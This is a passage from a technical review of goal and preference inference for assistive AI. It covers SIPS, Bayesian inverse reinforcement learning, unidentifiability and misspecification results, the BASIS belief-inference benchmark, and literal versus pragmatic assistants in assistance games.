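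The gem puzzle from the CLIPS tests, in which each key opens one door, shows the difference. Suppose the yellow gem is behind one door and the blue gem is behind two. A user with one key takes three steps towards the first door, then three steps back towards a second key. In this invented example, a Boltzmann-rational user steps in the better direction with probability 0.9 and in the other with probability 0.1. If the goal is yellow, the user took three good steps and then three bad ones. If the goal is blue, and the best route starts with the second key, the user took three bad steps and then three good ones. Either way the six steps have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1³, so they give the robot no evidence about which gem the user wants, although most people watching would now expect the user to go for the blue gem.

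A user who plans only a few steps at a time might set off for the door before noticing that the blue gem requires two keys, and that one oversight could explain the whole detour. If the oversight has a probability of 0.2, and a user who wants the yellow gem would abandon a good route with a probability of only 0.02, then with equal priors the posterior probability that the user wants the blue gem is 0.91.

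### How sequential inverse plan search works

Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method for inferring goals from users of this kind. Its user model has four steps:

1. The user draws a search budget at random, which is the number of states they will consider before acting. In the main tests the average was 38, and very long searches were rare.
2. The user searches for a route to the goal, looking first at states with a low estimated total cost. The choice is partly random, and the probability of looking at state s next is proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/ν). Here f is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the cost from s to the goal g, and ν sets how random the search is.
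3. When the budget runs out, the user follows the path to the last state they looked at.
4. At the end of that path, or if something unexpected happens, the user draws a new budget and plans again.

The rough estimate in step 2 can be as simple as the distance to the gem, ignoring walls and doors. A state close to the gem then looks promising even if the user has used their only key to get there, which is how the model produces plans that fail permanently.

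The robot can't consider every plan such a user might make, so it keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal, a partial plan and a weight. With three possible goals and ten hypotheses per goal, there are 30. After each observation, the robot extends any plan that has run out and multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. The probability of a goal is its hypotheses' share of the total weight.

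SIPS allows for small errors in observation, but a plan that puts the user one square from their actual position still loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a plan that predicts the right square. A few hypotheses can soon hold nearly all the weight. The robot then draws a new set of hypotheses in proportion to their weights, which drops the poor ones. In the version for badly suboptimal plans, the robot also tries goals near the user's current position and revises plans from about the point where they went wrong, so it can bring back a goal that it dropped too early.

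Assuming that users plan as they go saves computation. The robot calls the planner only when a hypothetical user would have stopped to plan, so it never has to work out the best action in every state for every goal.

### The comparison with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL that used a Boltzmann model and a list of goals. Ordinary Bayesian IRL must first calculate the value of actions throughout the environment, which in the gem puzzle means about 100,000 states. A second baseline was given all the test trajectories in advance and calculated values only for the states in them. No real assistant could have this information, but the baseline helps separate the effect of the user model from that of the computation.

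Volunteers watched ten trajectories in the gem puzzle, six of them suboptimal or failed, and judged how likely each goal was. There were eight volunteers according to the main text and five according to the supplement. SIPS's probabilities correlated with the average human judgment at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the IRL baseline with advance access. On one trajectory with backtracking, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The baseline kept favouring the yellow gem after the user turned back for a second key, because random errors can easily undo earlier steps.

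This baseline's computation was made easy, so the gap in correlation mostly reflects differences between the models. But part of the gap comes from how the baseline discounted future rewards, not from the difference between random errors and short plans. Discounting gave a distant gem little value, so the user's steps towards it looked almost random, and the baseline favoured the red gem early on for no good reason. A Boltzmann model with a fixed penalty per step would probably have avoided this.

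The next table gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the user's actions.

| Task | Goals | SIPS | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
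| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

Ordinary IRL did no better than guessing in the gem puzzle and the intrusion task, because its calculations had not converged after 250,000 iterations. They did converge in the taxi task, which has only 125 states, and ordinary IRL was well ahead of SIPS there by three-quarters of the way through the trajectory. By that point, the baseline with advance access was ahead of SIPS in all four tasks. SIPS's clearest advantage in accuracy is therefore early in the trajectory, when a helper has most to gain. Much of the rest of its lead over ordinary IRL comes from needing less computation.

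SIPS was much faster than ordinary IRL in the gem puzzle, averaging 0.86 seconds per step against 154. Nearly all of IRL's time went on preparation, which took 3,326 seconds. After that, it needed only 0.12 seconds per step, against 0.70 for SIPS. A robot that spent years in one unchanging kitchen could therefore spread the preparation time over many tasks, if the calculation converged. Some of the difference in speed may come from running the two programs on different computers and in different programming languages, but SIPS also examined far fewer states, about 2,100 against 250,000 for IRL.

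An adaptation of Ramírez and Geffner's plan recognition was often the most accurate method, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation as SIPS. It stopped working when a user's plan failed irreversibly. In one trajectory, the user used their only key on the first door towards the blue gem and could no longer reach any gem. SIPS inferred that the user wanted the blue gem. Plan recognition rated all three gems equally likely, since it counts only plans that succeed, and the IRL baseline inferred the red gem. A helper that had inferred the right goal could have fetched another key. Inferring goals from failed plans is the best reason to model limited search, but the evidence that SIPS can do this consists of a few hand-picked trajectories.

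SIPS also had an advantage in the table because its own user model generated the suboptimal trajectories. In a fairer test, five people solved the puzzles with goals the researchers had assigned. After three quarters of their actions, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems. SIPS was vulnerable to wrong assumptions about how users estimate the distance left to their goal. In the word puzzles, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated users relied on a much cruder estimate than it assumed, partly because those users behaved erratically.

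### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

SIPS and Boltzmann rationality explain the same detour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data is enough to infer a user's preferences and way of planning together without further assumptions. A designer who wants to avoid choosing between the two models would therefore still need other assumptions.

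They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and turns the reward function into a policy, π = p(R). Even an observer who knows the whole policy has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function is possible, because some planner will turn it into π. Here are three splits that fit the policy perfectly.

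| Planner | Reward function | Why the cook takes out the sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The cook wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | The cook wants to take out the sugar for its own sake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | The cook hates taking out the sugar and always does the most hateful thing |

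Amin and Singh could reduce the ambiguity of rewards by moving the walls of a maze, but their method relies on a user who plans well. New situations don't help here because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in each one.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that contains the true planner and reward function can produce the policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner. A few more lines can then construct any of the absurd explanations from the policy, so each is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation possible. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function also takes very little code, so an observer who prefers simplicity still can't distinguish what the cook wants from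 its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would have to include facts like these.

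Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. SIPS makes one such assumption, that users search towards what they want for as long as their budget lasts, and Boltzmann rationality makes another, that users choose good actions more often than bad ones. The theorem means that a good fit to behaviour can't by itself justify a user model, though it doesn't refute either method.

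Experiments with known goals can supply part of what is missing. Laidlaw and colleagues could see the blueprint that their Minecraft participants were following, so the recordings show how people act on a known goal. A robot can apply what it learns from such recordings to users whose goals it doesn't know, if people plan for their own goals much as they do for assigned ones. That is a more modest assumption than one about how rational people are in general. But this method may be hard to put into practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the user model and the reward function in separate steps.

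### How accurate the user model has to be

No user model will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming users are Boltzmann rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of the paper's grids, a simulated user who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one, a mistake the observer can avoid by knowing about the user's short horizon.

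Theorists disagree about how much a slightly wrong model of the user matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a badly wrong reward function, for any set of observations. Their proof relies on a hypothetical user who departs from the model only at the actions in the data, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

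They then prove a reassuring result under an extra condition, log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising the reward for an option makes a person less likely to take some other action, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, doesn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

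Here θ\* is the true reward parameter, θ̂ is the inferred one, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. D is the average difference between the model's predictions and the user's real choice probabilities in the situations the user encounters. Halving D halves the largest possible average error.

If users misjudge how the environment works, the bound on D contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so the bound can be very loose for users who plan far ahead. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

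Their experiments support the optimistic view in small cases. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, but the error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

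*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors a method can tolerate with unlimited data when any reward function is possible. A method that assumes perfectly optimal users tolerates none. A method that assumes Boltzmann-rational users still infers a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the user isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as the user sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. A wrong value of β does no harm either. But a user who plans in short stretches may choose the same suboptimal action nearly every time, and then the guarantee no longer applies, so systematic errors are much less safe to ignore than random ones.

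The guarantee also fails if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had supposed it would in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. An error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

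Potential shaping helps explain this. Suppose the cook gains 0.9Φ when the lemons reach the counter and loses Φ one step later, when they leave it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is discounted to 0.9Φ, so it cancels the gain and no behaviour can reveal Φ. With a discount factor of 0.95, the net result is a penalty of 0.05Φ. If Φ is 1,000, the penalty for using the counter is 50, which could easily outweigh the reward for the lemonade. A smaller error in the discount factor would need a larger Φ to produce the same penalty, but nothing in the behaviour limits Φ.

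Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preferences. A Boltzmann-rational user who is almost indifferent between lemonade and fish chooses each about half the time, so a slight miscount can make the wrong one look preferred. This matters little if the user is almost indifferent, but a user who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly also picks each about half the time.

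Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward changes that distance but not what the user wants, and two tiny reward functions can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. Both objections are fair, but Skalse and Abate's own results describe the worst case over all reward functions, and they acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may remove some of the problems. If the robot is choosing only between lemonade, fish and a shopping list, it cannot infer a reward of 1,000 on the counter, and a slightly wrong user model shifts the probabilities only slightly. The pessimistic results matter most for attempts to learn an unrestricted reward function and use it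 in new settings.

### Users who are wrong about the facts

A user who plans perfectly can still ask for the wrong thing if they don't know all the facts. Suppose the cook sends the robot out for lemons, and one cook in five insists on fresh ones. Those cooks make the request with probability 0.9, as do the others if they don't know there is a bottle of lemon juice in the fridge. If the others do know, they make it with probability only 0.1. A robot that assumes the cook knows about the bottle infers a probability of 0.69 that the cook insists on fresh lemons. If the robot instead assumes an even chance that the cook has overlooked the bottle, the probability is only 0.31. The robot should therefore infer the goal g and the user's belief b together, using P(u | g, b) as the likelihood of an utterance u.

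*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models take account of such beliefs. In its opening example, a program stops with the message "ModuleNotFoundError", and the user asks an assistant to reinstall the missing package. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of installed packages. Reinstalling the package would follow the instruction but not fix the error. The assistant should check which environment is active and switch to the right one.

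Their test has 390 cases about software, education, personal preferences and culture. In every case the user's request rests on a mistaken belief. A language model wrote the beliefs and requests based on existing datasets, along with ten turns of conversation for each case. The tested model is given what the user observed, the request, and 0, 5 or 10 turns of the conversation. It has to infer the user's belief and relevant background, and propose a solution. Another language model grades the answers against a checklist for each case. On 300 sampled answers, its grades for the solutions agreed with human experts' grades 83% of the time.

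Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of prompting the model. They either asked for the belief, the background and the solution in separate requests, or used a single prompt asking the model to infer the belief and background and use them in the solution. The table shows average solution scores over the four subjects.

| Model | Separate requests, no conversation | Guided prompt, no conversation | Guided prompt, 10 turns |
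|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

All six models did better on average with the guided prompt, even though it gave them no new information about the case. This suggests that models can often work out what a user believes but don't use it in their answers. General instructions to reason step by step helped much less. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.0 with them and 37.5 when the prompt directed it to the user's beliefs. Giving models the user's actual belief and background generally raised their scores further, while giving them another user's lowered the average for every model tested. The large improvement with ten turns of conversation is harder to interpret because the conversation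 contains clues about both the problem and the user.

In one of the cultural cases, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube, and asks for help. The model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture. GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go in the boiling water and described a better way to prepare it.

Training can improve this behaviour. Ruan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for inferring beliefs and backgrounds correctly as well as for good solutions. Training raised its average solution score in ten-turn conversations from 31.6 to 41.1.

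In a sample of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, about 47% of the instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and the agents noticed this and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes instructions that only left something out, so it overstates how often users were mistaken.

The main weakness of the BASIS test is that the user is always wrong. A prompt that tells the model to consider the user's beliefs can therefore only help, and a model that distrusted every request might also score well. Real users are often right, and a programmer who asks to reinstall a package may know that it is corrupted. A fair test would include such cases and count how often the assistant overrules a sound request. In the Python example, the assistant doesn't have to guess whether the user's belief is true, because it can quickly check the active environment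 without changing anything.

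## Whether users speak in order to be understood

When a cook makes lemonade alone, it doesn't matter whether the lemons or the sugar come out first. If a robot is watching to work out what the cook is making, sugar is the better first choice, because lemons would also suit grilled fish. A literal user acts only to get the task done, while a pedagogic user takes out the sugar first to help the robot infer the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best behaviour for someone working alone is not always the best in an assistance game, so users can gain by teaching.

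The assistant has to assume that the user is either literal or pedagogic. In this section, a literal assistant infers the goal on the first assumption and a pragmatic assistant on the second. (The literal assistants in the CLIPS tests inferred no goal at all.) *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must learn from one demonstration whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal user is equally likely to cross it or keep to the pavement, while a pedagogic user always crosses it. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the user keep to the pavement raises the probability that the grass is off limits to 0.67 if it is a literal assistant and to 1 if it is a pragmatic one. The literal assistant is needlessly unsure if the user was pedagogic, and the pragmatic assistant is certain on weak evidence if the user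 was literal and happened to take the pavement.

### Rational speech act theory

Linguists have a mathematical model of the same reasoning for words. Rational speech act theory describes a speaker who chooses words by predicting how a listener will take them, and a listener who interprets the words by asking why the speaker chose them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the model in three layers:

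- **Literal listener:** P_L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true of s, and 0 otherwise
- **Speaker:** P_S(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log P_L0(s | u) − C(u)])
- **Pragmatic listener:** P_L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · P_S(u | s)

Here s is what the speaker means, u is the utterance and C(u) is the effort of saying it. The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful words, as β does for actions.

Their example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", all equally easy to say. Suppose the speaker says "blue" and α is 1.

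| Object | Literal listener hears "blue" | Speaker who means this object says "blue" | Pragmatic listener hears "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Blue circle | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A speaker who means the blue circle does better to say "circle" than "blue", because a literal listener who hears "circle" always picks the right object, while one who hears "blue" picks it only half the time. The speaker therefore says "circle" twice as often as "blue". A speaker who means the blue square has no such word, since "square" is also true of the green one. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore favours the blue square, and with α = 4 its probability rises to 0.89. The listener's prior expectations can outweigh this preference. If the prior were 0.7 for the circle and 0.3 for the blue square, then with α = 1 the circle would remain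 more likely, at 0.61.

People follow only part of this model. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* found that speakers in one-round games of this type choose informative words, but that listeners rarely take advantage of this, and a model of literal listeners fitted their choices equally well. The finding about listeners matters less for an assistant, because the assistant is the listener and its designer can make it reason as carefully as the mathematics allows. The assistant still needs users to be informative speakers, which is the part of the model that the study supported.

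Listeners also adjust their interpretations to the speaker. In both experiments in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, participants were more likely to read an ambiguous message pragmatically if they believed it came from another adult than if they believed it came from a four-year-old.

### Teaching and interpreting in an assistance game

A speaker in this theory wants the listener to end up with the right belief. A cook wants lemonade, and cares what the robot believes only because a well-informed robot is more help. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought the theory into assistance games with this change. Their user follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action now depends on b, the robot's current probabilities for the possible goals:

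P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

The robot uses this formula as its likelihood when it updates b. The definition is therefore circular, because the value of the user's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues look for two rules, one for the user and one for the robot, that are consistent with each other, and calculate them by working backwards from the last step of the task. They assume that the user can see what the robot is about to do and can estimate what it believes.

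In a kitchen example, a user wants soup but the robot expects salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach, and only the robot can purée the tomatoes for soup. On the second turn, the user does nothing. A pedagogic user who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic assistant switches to soup. The literal assistant sees the same actions but never infers that the user wants soup, because it assumes the user acts as if the robot already knew the recipe.

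The next table gives the share of games with four possible recipes in which the pair made the right dish.

| User | Literal user and assistant | Pedagogic user and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

With four recipes, guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time, and neither pair does much better than that when the user is very erratic. The assistant's model of its user is correct throughout, so these figures measure what teaching can achieve when both the user and the assistant expect it.

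The user and the robot also have to expect the same code. Fisac and colleagues imagine a user with a blue button and a red one, and a robot that can fetch a blue or a red object. The blue button could mean either object, provided both parties follow the same code. Neither code is mathematically better, but people would settle on the obvious one, in which blue means blue.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve such games. In the coordinator version of the game, the planner has to evaluate every possible rule for the user. But because the user knows the goal, the planner can calculate the user's best reply directly once it has a candidate plan for the robot. With three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes,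 the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method also works for users who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of the actions.

In one of the solutions, the user wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. A user who wants soup prepares tomatoes. A user who wants a sandwich could usefully add bread but does nothing, because bread also goes with soup and might mislead the robot.

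Malik and colleagues also paired each assistant with users who didn't match its assumptions. In the table, the assistant assumes the correct rate of user mistakes, but may be wrong about whether the user is teaching.

| User | Pragmatic assistant | Literal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, some mistakes | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
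| Literal, some mistakes | 41% | 48% |

The user's behaviour mattered much more than the assistant's. The pragmatic assistant's lead in the third row is probably chance, since an assistant with the correct model of its user can't do worse on average than one with the wrong model. Its lead in the second row is also fragile, because a literal assistant that wrongly assumed its users made no mistakes scored 97% with the same users.

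Twelve people then tried both assistants in a pilot study. Overall, they made the right recipe slightly more often with the pragmatic assistant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its advantage was clear when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the twelve preferred it. The researchers had told participants which assistant was designed to be taught, and most participants had technical backgrounds. Even so, many said they had behaved much the same with both. One said they had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with both.

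### The inference ceiling

A literal assistant can be impossible to correct, at least for one step, however clearly the user acts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a building task that starts with two stacked blocks. The user adds a third block and then the robot adds a fourth, each either at the side or on top. The goal is either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

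Suppose that the user wants the low shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability b. The only good move is to place a block at the side. A literal user who wanted the tall shape could start with either move, and if perfectly rational would choose each half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal assistant calculates

P(low | side) = b · 1 / [b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½] = 2b / (1 + b)

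From a prior of 0.2, no user can raise the probability of the shape they want above 0.33. Making the user more rational doesn't help, because the side move is one of the two best moves for the tall shape. The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user placed a block on top instead, the result would be worse, because the robot would then be certain of the tall shape and would finish it with a block at the side.

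The threshold is a prior of one third, which the side move raises to exactly one half. If the prior is lower than one third, neither move stops the robot from building the wrong thing. The result does not cover unusual moves, such as putting a block far from the others, which might make a cautious robot stop.

More generally, if an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m best actions for a single rival goal, the ceiling is mb / [mb + k(1 − b)]. A kitchen robot faces the same problem when the cook's only sensible next step would also suit a more popular dish.

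### How one round of best responses removes the ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from the literal user and let each side respond to the other once:

1. A literal assistant updates its beliefs as above and chooses its action by a Boltzmann formula, so it sometimes picks the worse one.
2. A pedagogic user predicts how this assistant will respond to each move, and chooses the move with the best expected result.
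3. A pragmatic assistant interprets the move as coming from this pedagogic user.

Each correctly placed block adds 1 point and each misplaced block subtracts 1. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape and β = 1 for the literal assistant, the pedagogic user in step 2 can expect these scores.

| User's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

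The ceiling disappears in the second row. A literal user who wanted the tall shape had no reason to prefer either move, but a pedagogic user prefers to place a block on top, because the literal assistant is then certain of the goal and more likely to respond correctly. A block at the side is now the best move only for the low shape, so the pragmatic assistant can read it as a signal for that shape. If the user is perfectly rational, the probability of the low shape rises from 0.2 to 1.

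Real users will be noisier than that. If the pedagogic user also follows a Boltzmann formula, the probability after a block at the side is 0.31 for β = 1, which is below the ceiling of 0.33. It rises to 0.71 for β = 5 and 0.95 for β = 10.

The signal also depends on the literal assistant making occasional mistakes. If it never made any, it would build the tall shape after either move, and the user would have no reason to prefer one move over the other. As its mistakes become rarer, the scores differ less, and the user has to choose more precisely for the signal to be detectable.

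One round is enough to reach the best possible pair of strategies in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, no action is a best signal for two goals, and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The pair therefore does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, and no strategy can do better than that. The calculation takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, user actions and robot actions, which avoids the difficulty of solving the full POMDP. Many tasks aren't action-separable. For example, if lemonade and lemon cake both start with lemons and sugar, one action may have to signal both.

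The block-building test calculates probabilities for a range of priors and values of β, with no human participants. The curves confirm that the literal assistant stops at the ceiling and that the pragmatic assistant passes it if the user is rational enough. They do not show whether people would place blocks as the modeled user does.

### Why a literal assistant is safer when the user is unknown

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake does more harm, taking a pedagogic user literally or reading lessons into the behaviour of a literal one. They prove that the second is at least as bad in any game where both parties receive the same reward. If U(user, assistant) is the average reward of a pair, then

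U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic user, so replacing it with a literal one can't help. The second holds because the purpose of teaching is to do at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user does. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal user, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. The proof requires only that the pedagogic user do no worse than a literal user when the assistant is literal, so the teaching doesn't have to be perfect.

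To illustrate the order with the building task, suppose one user in five wants the low shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes.

| User | Assistant | Right shape built |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 60% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which four in five users want. The pragmatic assistant builds the low shape whenever it sees a block at the side. Half the literal users who want the tall shape start with a block there, so the pragmatic assistant builds the wrong shape for them.

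The theorem ranks the pairs, but a designer choosing between the assistants also needs to know how many users are pedagogic. With these numbers, the two assistants do equally well if half of users are pedagogic. If one user in a hundred wanted the low shape, the pragmatic assistant would do better only if at least about 98% of users were pedagogic.

### Experiments with people who were trying to teach

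Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings of 60 people that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group played only to earn points. The other group also knew that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would count as a bonus. People in this group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over them to show the learner that they were safe.

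Each assistant then had to infer which of the eight reward functions the person had. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal assistant did at least as well as the pragmatic one even with people who were teaching, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic assistant did better when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its lack of advantage with real teachers must be due to how they differ from the model.

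Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group barely taught, since the pedagogic model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

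A more accurate user model didn't solve the problem. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes far better than either model alone, yet the pragmatic assistant did no better when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan show that predicting behaviour and inferring goals are different tasks with a small numerical example, retold here with cooks. Three cooks want lemonade, and one of them takes out lemons first. Six want fish, and two of them take out lemons first. A model that correctly gives the fish cooks a one-third probability of taking out lemons first predicts the data four times as well as one that gives them two thirds. But with equal priors, when a cook takes out lemons first, the accurate model gives fish a probability of 0.5, while the inaccurate one gives it 0.67, which is correct because two of the three cooks who did so wanted fish. The inaccurate model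 infers the goal better here only because its error cancels out the error in the priors. A designer therefore needs to check the whole inference, including the priors, against known goals.

### Does a more responsive assistant answer the objection?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the user does, whether or not its model of the user is accurate, and so gives the user more control. This is true in the building task. With the pragmatic assistant, a block at the side produces the low shape and a block on top produces the tall one, while both moves produce the tall shape with the literal assistant.

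The ranking holds despite this reply. In the table above, the more responsive assistant gives literal users the wrong shape twice as often as the less responsive one does. Users gain little from being able to steer the assistant if they don't know that it will treat a move as a signal.

The reply is much stronger when the robot's priors are wrong. The calculation behind the table assumes that these priors match the share of users who want each shape. Suppose instead that the robot gives the low shape a probability of 0.2 when half the users want it. The literal assistant still always builds the tall shape and is now right only 50% of the time. The pragmatic assistant relies less on the mistaken prior, so it is right 75% of the time with literal users and 100% with pedagogic ones.

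Repetition also favours the pragmatic assistant. A literal user who gets the wrong shape once can place a block on top next time, and may soon learn what each move does. Nothing the user could learn would help with the literal assistant. The reply therefore gives a good reason to prefer a pragmatic assistant when the assistant starts out overconfident or serves the same people for a long time. Milli and Dragan's objection still holds for one-off encounters with users whose goals the assistant can predict well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the argument in a few sentences and don't test it on users who behave differently from the model.

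### Inferring how the user is communicating

Another way to limit the damage is to infer how the user communicates as well as the reward. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each participant could see the tourist's first patch and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three unknown patches. They could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as how much spots are worth. Most used instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more.

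An assistant that doesn't know how far ahead the user is thinking can therefore get a clue from the form of the advice. An instruction suggests that the user is thinking only of the present patch, so the assistant should be careful about generalizing from it. Sumers and colleagues compared how well different listeners would choose in future patches after hearing each of the 2,772 pieces of advice.

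| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the words at face value | 0.79 |
| Assumes the user is thinking only of the present patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the user is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the user was told about | 0.93 |
| Infers how far ahead the user is thinking | 0.94 |

The face-value listener is a weak baseline. It obeys an instruction but picks at random when the mushroom it was told to pick isn't there, whereas Milli and Dragan's literal assistant would have inferred something about the user's preferences. The second listener is closer to that assistant, and the improvement from 0.83 to 0.94 suggests that inferring the user's intentions is worthwhile. Inferring them even worked slightly better than knowing the number of patches, because people didn't always adapt to that number as the theory predicts.

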